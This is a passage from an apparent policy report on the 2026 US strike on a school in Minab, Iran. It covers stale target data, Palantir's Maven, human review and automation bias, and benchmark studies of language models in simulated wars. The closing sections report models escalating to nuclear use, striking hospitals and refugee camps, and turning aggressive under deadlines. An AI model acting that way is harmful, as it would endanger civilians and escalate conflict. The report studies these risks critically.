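The United States has never formally accepted responsibility. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the CENTCOM commander, told the House Armed Services Committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). This almost certainly means that an American missile hit the school, but Cooper did not say so directly. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose"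 and that "mistakes are made".

Trump was less definite in July, when he told Fox News it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by American forces had led to the strike. He then suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, also quotes him as doubting there could be "a conclusive report". As of mid-September, the administration had still not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

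### How the school stayed on the target list

The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. The building had once been inside the base. Livingstone cites Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the two appears between 2013 and 2016. *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (Mabourakh, 2026) cites an NPR analysis that found the building had been a working school since at least 2016.

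Bloomberg published the fullest account of the error in September, citing Pentagon officials familiar with the internal investigation. Kalinin (2026), in *Удар США по школе в Иране* ("The US strike on a school in Iran"), summarises it for the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Military intelligence had listed the site as an IRGC facility for years. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database target planners used, and nobody copied the correction across.

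The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both that database, known as MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, when Bloomberg asked about the flaws, a spokesperson spoke only in general terms about the thorough work of the agency's analysts. In a July letter published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence had warned that it should come off. That is a stronger claim than Bloomberg's, which was only that the change to the building had been noted.

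CNN's sources described a second failure, much closer to the strike, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained these warnings.

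Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon had cut the teams responsible for protecting civilians by about 90 percent. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, a cut that Zhang (2026) had reported in July in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*. No member of the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg attributed this partly to decisions about the team's role, so restoring the posts might not have been enough. Ten people could not have examined every target on a day when American forces struck more than a thousand, but they could have started with buildings that stood next to military bases and had been given their own wall and gate.

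### The unpublished investigation

American forces normally assess a strike in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Staff had finished both within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July nobody had ordered the third stage, and Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a notable strike.

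They connected the decision to a 2025 DIA assessment that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, which contradicted Trump. The agency's director later lost his job. A US official told CNN instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that agencies that might have had a role in the strike should not take part. That concern is reasonable for the DIA, which oversees the database at fault, but it does not explain why CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

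An unnamed general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation and submitted the April report to CENTCOM. The command, whose own decisions were under investigation, then held on to the report. The same US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. In July about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Representative Jason Crow asked on 13 October for a publication date, and two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections.

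### The database, Maven and Claude

The evidence that faulty target data led to the strike is far stronger than the evidence implicating Maven's software or the language model. Accounts of the strike often attribute it to "AI" without separating the three. In March, people familiar with the incident told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Bloomberg's and CNN's sources agree. The target's entry had been wrong for years before the Pentagon put a language model on a classified network.

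Maven's part is less certain. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that it cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. According to Kalinin, some CENTCOM staff had expected the system to expose old or contradictory intelligence by itself. If so, this was an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff relied on Maven for a check it apparently did not perform. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike.

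Bloomberg's account is hard to reconcile with CNN's. If commanders saw repeated warnings about old intelligence, they did not need Maven to discover the problem. The alerts may have been in a different program, or they may have appeared on so many targets that people stopped paying attention. Anyone assigning blame would need to know which, because dismissing a visible warning is a commander's decision, while a warning that never reaches the screen is a fault in the system's design or procurement.

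Claude's role in processing this target, if any, is unknown. It could have summarised the file on the site or helped to rank it, but the site could also have passed through the targeting process without the use of any language model. Only the stored questions and answers, if CENTCOM kept them, could settle this.

### Was it simply human error?

In March, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans for the strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of CENTCOM, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation.

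Petraeus is very likely right that a person made the final decision, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human process. But the official records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, so a person relying on that label could have approved the target without knowing it was a school.

The Belgrade embassy bombing, which involved an outdated map, is a better argument for treating Minab as an ordinary intelligence failure. A correction can get stuck between two unconnected databases whatever software planners use afterwards. AI did not create the error at Minab, but it may have made the error less likely to be caught, by leaving less time to notice it and by giving staff a reason to think the checking was already done. How much weight to give this possibility depends on what the investigators found about the hours when CENTCOM assembled the first day's target list.

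### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council created the fact-finding mission in 2022 to investigate abuses in Iran, and most of its September 2026 report concerns crimes by the Iranian government. The mission also found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, both at Minab and in a strike the same day on a sports hall in Lamerd, where 22 people died. CENTCOM denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which a criminal conviction requires.

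The mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target at Minab. It called the failure "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the United States had acted wilfully, in the sense of recklessly. Anzalone writes that the mission found the school to have been "intentionally targeted", but the passages Anzalone quotes support only the narrower claim that the United States aimed at the building and was reckless about what it was.

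The mission had to infer this state of mind from outside. According to Shalev, its members wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. They cited civil society organisations that considered outdated intelligence the most likely cause. The inference about state of mind is still fair, because the mission described the school as "clearly identifiable" and the attacker had some of the best satellite imagery in the world.

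In March, Orenstein thought a war crimes charge would fail if nobody in the chain knew the truth. CNN reported the bypassed warnings more than three months later, and if its report is accurate, his analysis needs adjusting. The Rome Statute's requirement of knowledge would still be hard to meet, because a commander who is warned that a file is old does not necessarily know that the building is a school. But a commander who overrides such a warning has consciously taken a risk, which is close to the recklessness that the Yugoslav tribunal accepted in the Galić case. Dereliction of duty, the charge Orenstein considered realistic, would become plausible against the senior officers who approved the strikes as well as the analysts beneath them.

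### What CENTCOM changed

CENTCOM responded partly by using more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more publicly available information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

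These changes address the error at Minab. Public sources would probably have identified the school, and software can compare thousands of entries with a commercial map far faster than people can. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases. Unless a person corrects them, the mistake remains for the next user, who may be working in a different program.

More flags will also achieve little if CNN's sources are right that commanders bypassed existing alerts. But the changes do alter the argument about responsibility. Before the strike, Palantir could say that finding flaws in the intelligence was not its job, and that staff who expected Maven to do it were mistaken. Maven now performs such checks, so it is more reasonable for staff to rely on them, and Palantir will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for a flaw that the software misses.

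### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American strikes show how accountability worked before language models were used in targeting. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for a Taliban-held building several hundred metres away. They had taken off without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that did have the list, but nobody there noticed the match. Software far simpler than a language model could have caught the mistake by automatically comparing the coordinates with the list.

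On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and mistook ordinary errands for preparations to bomb the airport. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, at first called the strike "righteous". CENTCOM admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike, after *The New York Times* had challenged the official account.

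| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 (to 23 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | US accepted responsibility within days | CENTCOM's commander took responsibility after 19 days | Strike "correlated" with a US attack; no formal acceptance |
| Explanation | Redacted report of more than 3,000 pages after seven months | Public briefing on a classified review; the *Times* later obtained redacted pages by suing | Initial report submitted in April, unpublished |
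| Consequence | 16 people disciplined, no criminal charges | Nobody disciplined | None announced |
| Remedy | Presidential apology, payments to victims, money for a new hospital | Apology, with promises of payment and help to relocate | None reported |

Kunduz comes closest to meeting all four requirements, but it is a weak model. MSF called the punishments out of proportion to the destruction and asked for an independent international investigation, which never took place. CENTCOM concluded that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but that the attack was not a war crime, because it was unintentional. The Kabul review found no violation of law and attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication. A military can kill civilians by mistake and discipline nobody even when AI is not involved.

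Software has made it harder to explain the Minab strike and establish who was responsible. Investigators of the earlier strikes could concentrate on what a fairly small group of people had seen and said over a few hours. At Minab they must also trace an entry through years of database records and several organisations, some of which already deflect responsibility. Palantir says the data was not its responsibility, and some of those involved in the investigation say CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on Maven. The analysts in Kabul watched their target all day and misunderstood what they saw, whereas a careful check of recent images of Minab would probably have been enough to catch the mistake. A system that produces target lists in minutes makes such a check less likely unless someone sets aside time for it.

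None of this accounts for the missing consequences and remedies, or for the failure to publish even a redacted report.

After Kabul, the Pentagon at least tried to learn from its mistakes. Its August 2022 plan placed civilian-protection specialists in the military commands and set up a centre to support them. The department had largely eliminated such posts by the time of the Minab strike. At the end of August 2026, NPR reported that the Pentagon was considering restoring part of the programme.

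## Does human approval of each target amount to control?

When asked about AI in the war with Iran, American officials have stressed that a person makes the decisions. On 11 March Admiral Cooper promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and added that AI tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. CSET, Kahn's research centre at Georgetown, opens a study of decision-support systems with Cooper's statement, while Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) sets it against the risks. The speed Cooper praised can leave people too little time to decide well. Somebody very probably approved the strike on the school at Minab, so human approval was not enough to prevent it.

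### Control and judgement

Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a term no treaty defines. Article 36, a British advocacy group, brought the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013. It argued that someone who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them is not in control, even if nothing fires without them.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge. If the presence of children is a reason not to attack, for example, it must change what the system recommends. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise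 their own moral responsibility for the results. If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, the targeting process failed the tracking condition, because the building's conversion into a school did not change the recommendation.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have argued that the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon, and that a commander can exercise judgement in advance by choosing where and when to switch a system on. A ship's crew could hardly approve every shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. But the word "appropriate" leaves the department to set its own standard. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January memo had "apparently removed" even this requirement.

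For software like Maven, "judgment" is arguably a better word than "control". A person already has complete mechanical control, because the platform cannot fire anything by itself, but that person may give the order without the thinking that should come before it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both affect the human role in targeting. But *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems.

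### What a reviewer needs

Approval works as a check only if the reviewer would probably notice a bad target and could stop the strike. To do that, the reviewer needs time, independent evidence, training and real power to refuse.

Evidence is independent if it does not come from the software that made the recommendation. A lawyer who reads the same machine-written summary as the analyst adds a legal opinion but does not independently check the facts. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. The rule is sensible, but the source also has to be recent. Otherwise, the rule would not have been enough at Minab if planners had treated the official database as the non-AI source.

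Training has to cover the mistakes a particular model makes, because reviewers can trust software too little as well as too much. Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators who learn to distrust a system will bypass it. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for adopting new models within 30 days of their release, which leaves little time to find out how each one fails, let alone teach reviewers about those failures.

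Whether reviewers can refuse a target is harder to judge from outside. A military lawyer advises but does not normally hold a veto. An analyst has to justify delaying a nomination to superiors who want the list by morning, but does not have to explain approving one. CNN's report that senior commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence suggests that, before Minab, even a well-founded objection might not have stopped a strike. It would help to know how often reviewers reject nominations and whether commanders then reinstate them.

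Reviewers who approve or reject each item on a ranked list also have no say over the options that the software left out, because they never see them. Drinkall distinguishes systems that give a commander a clearer picture of the battlefield from those that suggest courses of action and so change which options the commander considers.

### Two illustrations

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates of what happened at CENTCOM.

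If 1,000 nominations arrive in 24 hours and ten reviewers are on duty at all times, the reviewers have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per nomination. At 5,000 nominations, the daily capacity that Manson gives for the system, they have just under three minutes for each. If an analyst, a lawyer and the commander's delegate must each review every nomination, and all three roles are filled from the same ten people, each reviewer has less than five minutes per nomination at 1,000 a day and less than one minute at 5,000.

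Staff have much more time for each new target if others were prepared before the war. If they had already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets and needed five minutes to recheck each, they could spend 52 minutes on each of the remaining 200. The recheck still matters, because the school at Minab had been on the target list for years.

More reviewers would help too, but commanders also value speed. Military planners often describe fighting as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, in which the faster side has the advantage. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN (in a story carried by ABC17 News) that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must complete this loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper, accepts that this speed has real military value but argues that short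 decision windows turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

For the second illustration, suppose that 30 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors let 12 through, and reviewers who catch 20 percent let 24 through. Both groups approved every target individually, so both comply with a rule that requires human approval.

A second reviewer is more likely to catch errors the first one missed if they work from different evidence. A lawyer who caught 60 percent of the 12 remaining errors would leave about five. If the lawyer relied on the same summary as the analyst, they would tend to miss the same errors, and the number would stay close to 12.

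Better software may help less than expected, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If an upgrade halved the wrong nominations from 30 to 15, but reviewers relaxed and caught only 20 percent of them instead of 60, 12 would get through, the same number as before.

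### What experiments show about automation bias

Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Bloomberg reported that CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence by itself. If so, they made an error of omission.

The armed forces knew about the problem long before language models. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, after the system misclassified both aircraft as missiles. The crews had very little time to decide, and their training had encouraged them to trust the system.

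Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (who also described Claude's place in the Pentagon's systems) ran the largest experiment in a security setting. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw a suggestion attributed to either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could change their answer.

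People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms, those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make some of them more prone to that bias. But the participants were members of the public, and the suggestion was a simple identification with no written argument.

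More recent studies have tested people working with language models. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, reports three experiments in which 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when its answer was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People who consulted it overruled a wrong answer only about one time in five. The effect persisted under time pressure, and also when participants were paid for correct answers and told how they had done.

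The most worrying result for targeting is that money and feedback did not solve the problem, because targeting reviewers may wait months to learn that they were wrong, if they ever do. But the puzzles were designed to mislead, so a trained analyst would probably catch ordinary mistakes more often than one time in five.

Expertise does not fully protect people from errors in an AI system's advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the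 others, even though they were free to ignore the advice.

None of these participants was choosing targets. Military staffs work in teams, and their procedures should catch some individual mistakes, but they also work under pressures that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly argues that current model tests reveal little about how people use the systems in hurried, hierarchical settings.

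### Text, scores and marked images

When Maven's computer vision draws a yellow box on a satellite photograph, the analyst can look at the same pixels and disagree. A score does not show its grounds, but a score of 70 out of 100 at least indicates uncertainty. A language model's paragraph gives reasons in the style of a colleague's report. Readers tend to judge it by whether the reasons make sense, but the reasons can make sense even when the paragraph is wrong. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will make operators too deferential, and Opinio Juris adds that developers optimise many models for user engagement, which can have the same effect.

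In experiments reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve the answers. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect how confident the model was.

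In an experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations led participants to rely more on a language model's answers, including the wrong ones (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency they could spot.

Neither team compared text with a marked image, so the idea that prose is the more dangerous format for targeting is still a guess. The experiments do suggest some simple improvements. A summary could show the date of every file it used, link to the original and mark disagreements between sources, which would give the reader something to check. Removing those disagreements to make the summary easier to read would take away one of the few cues that made people in Kim's experiment more careful.

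### Lavender and the Gospel

The most serious allegations that human approval became a formality concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza, the Gospel and Lavender. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender reportedly uses machine learning to rate how likely a person is to be a militant, from 1 to 100. As far as public accounts show, neither system is a language model.

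*'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes the Israeli army's Lavender system based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army authorised its wide use after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred and found it about 90 percent accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The sources said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

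An error rate of 10 percent across the whole list would mean that up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The army did not necessarily attack all of them, and the figure depends on what counted as an error and how the army defined a militant.

The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling *The Guardian* that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the conditions in international law and its own directives. A database that analysts consult is very different from a list they approve, and outsiders cannot tell which description is right without seeing the system or its logs. The military's statement about analysts also describes what they are required to do, whereas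 Abraham's sources described what they did in practice.

If the sources are right, a staff shortage does not fully explain the 20-second reviews. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock could have spent 14.4 minutes on each of 37,000 people in 37 days. The sources described pressure from superiors for more targets, which suggests that someone chose speed over checking. Abraham's earlier investigation, *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), quoted a former Israeli chief of staff as saying that the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, compared with 50 a year in Gaza previously.

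Responsible Statecraft accuses the people in the loop of "laundering algorithmic decisions" with a veneer of authorisation. A joint statement published by Amnesty International USA makes the opposite complaint, that an appearance of algorithmic objectivity can cover up crimes committed by people. Both can be true of the same strike, since an officer can point to the machine's rating while the army points to the officer's approval. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions. If so, the officer's approval added almost no fresh judgement.

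### The hearing of 16 September 2026

The main warning from witnesses at a congressional hearing was that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that can hold hearings but does not write legislation.

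The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), named five witnesses: Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment; Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch; Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA; Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance; and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston who had previously advised the Air Force on AI. Human Rights Watch had called in June, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), for a moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting. Amnesty International USA's joint statement went into the hearing record.

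The warning is consistent with the experiments. But the panel included no serving officials, so nobody on it could speak for CENTCOM about how many people reviewed each target or how long they spent on it. Those numbers would do more to settle the argument than further testimony about the general risk.

### Could AI protect civilians?

People also kill civilians by mistake without AI, as they did in the strikes on Kunduz and Kabul. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led CENTCOM, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, draws the line between AI that supports the decisions leading to a strike and AI that controls them. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that the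 American military stays on the supporting side of that line, since Army doctrine keeps final approval with the commander.

That is a good argument against the claim that machines have taken over command. It is weaker evidence that humans are in control, because a manual can establish who must approve a target but not how carefully anyone examined it. Deptula's distinction is also hard to apply when a reviewer has three minutes and a ranked list.

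The case for software that warns of reasons not to strike is more persuasive. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, proposed tools that would warn of civilians entering an area, detect protective symbols such as a red cross, and identify changes since planners estimated the likely harm. Automation bias would then partly protect civilians, because a reviewer who deferred to a false alarm would call off or delay a legitimate strike. But reviewers might take the absence of an alarm as proof that a target was safe to hit.

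Deptula doubts that older safeguards would carry over to a war with a power such as China. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, he argues that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be useful at the much greater pace and scale of such a war. If he is right about the pace, automatic checks become more valuable because people will have even less time to do the checks themselves.

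Testing whether AI reduces civilian harm would require data that the Pentagon has not published. Researchers would need to know whether AI contributed to each strike and at which step, how long reviewers spent on it, and how many nominations they rejected. They would also need civilian harm to be investigated in the same way whether or not AI was involved, using reports from people on the ground as well as drone video. They would have to compare similar targets, because a bridge chosen months in advance is easier to get right than a moving car.

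Commanders could measure the catch rate by planting nominations they know to be wrong, with a safeguard to stop these nominations before any order goes out. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Testing reviewers at different workloads would replace the illustration's 60 and 20 percent with measured rates and show at what point extra speed starts to reduce accuracy.

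Analysts would have to compare the number of mistaken strikes as well as the error rate. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but tripled the number of strikes, mistaken strikes would rise by half. More civilians could then die even though advocates of the technology were truthfully reporting greater precision.

The military may not even have a record of whether AI was used in a strike. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

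## How reliable are language models in military decisions, and how are they tested?

The more wrong nominations the software makes, the more a reviewer has to catch. Testers can measure these errors directly in image-recognition software because it performs a single task. They show it thousands of pictures whose contents they already know and count the mistakes, separately for clear weather and for snow.

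A general-purpose language model is much harder to test than a system built for one task. An analyst may ask it to summarise a file or compare two ports, and many such requests have several acceptable answers. The answer also depends on how the analyst words the question and which documents the retrieval software supplies, so the same model can do well at one military command and badly at another. Suppliers also keep changing their models. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the practice of testing a system once and then using it for years is therefore obsolete.

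On HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark, leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Asked about things that do not exist, they invented answers up to 94 percent of the time. These figures are a poor guide to the error rate inside Maven. The models are now old, and the questions tested recall of training data, whereas classified systems normally retrieve the relevant documents first. Only the Pentagon could measure Maven's error rate, using its own files and analysts' questions.

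### Simulated wars

Outside researchers cannot test the classified systems, so they test commercial models in fictional crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 each play eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All the models tended to escalate, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date, and the study matters now mainly because others have reused its design.

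Drinkall adapted it to test which targets a model would strike. In each simulation, the same model runs six unnamed nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. On every turn, each nation picks up to three of 30 actions, from sending a message to bombing a city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes per simulation on purely civilian targets. The menu has five such targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. A separate count covers dual-use targets, such as bridges and power stations, which an attacker may sometimes lawfully hit. To measure harm, Drinkall gave every civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of expected civilian casualties, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a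 railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. The mean score is the average of these numbers over all such strikes, and the maximum score is the average of the highest number from each simulation. A model that hit one bridge and one railway station in a single simulation would have a mean score of 17.5 and a maximum score of 30.

| Drinkall's results | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
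| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Drinkall found a statistically significant difference in civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, but not between GPT-4o and either of them. Dual-use strikes did not differ significantly between models. LLaMA-3.1 also had the highest mean casualty score, at 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. For the three models together, the score rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which is a reason to test long planning sessions as well as single questions.

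Civilian strikes were a small share of the models' actions. If six nations each took three actions on each of 14 turns, a run would have 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes per run would be about 1.4 percent. But a single strike on a hospital is a grave violation, and a model that orders at least one civilian strike in two out of three runs is not a safe source of plans.

The design limits how far these results apply to Maven. Nobody reviewed the models' choices, and the study had no human comparison group. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The menu also labelled every target correctly, so the simulations tested whether a model would strike something described to it as a hospital. They did not test what happens when the description is wrong, as it was at Minab, where the database described a school as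 a military facility.

### How much the settings matter

Elbaum and Panter (2025), of the Council on Foreign Relations, think the alarm over such results is premature. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, they reran a simplified version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action by how far it escalated the conflict, from −2 for opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and tested two simple ways to reduce escalation.

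One way to reduce escalation was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Another was to add up to 50 words of instructions. Telling the model to write out its thoughts on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions. Asking it to balance its goals against the risks cut the score by 28 percent, and adding a summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 percent.

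These effects are large, but they come from one small model and ten runs of each version. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that did nothing would have scored well. The results are also less reassuring than Elbaum and Panter suggest, because if 50 words can halve escalation, other words can presumably raise it. A model's behavior under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave under another. Writing the standing instructions for a military assistant is a safety decision, probably made by the integrator.

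### What tests of newer models found

Several teams have since tested models from late 2025 and early 2026. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 expert-written scenarios, with every question asked five times. The team came from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning tools for the Pentagon. On questions about escalation, models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others.

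Some of that inconsistency comes from the test, which ran at a temperature of 1, a setting that lets answers vary between runs. The most consistent model on these questions, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 percent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ. The benchmark had no correct answers to grade against. It also had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether a panel of generals would be more consistent than the models.

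Time pressure can sharply change a model's behaviour. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was passive and used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time. With a deadline, it used them in every game. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even the smallest. The sample is small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study cannot fully separate their effects. Playing a nuclear power is also very different from summarising target files for an analyst. But a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have approved GPT-5.2 as the cautious choice.

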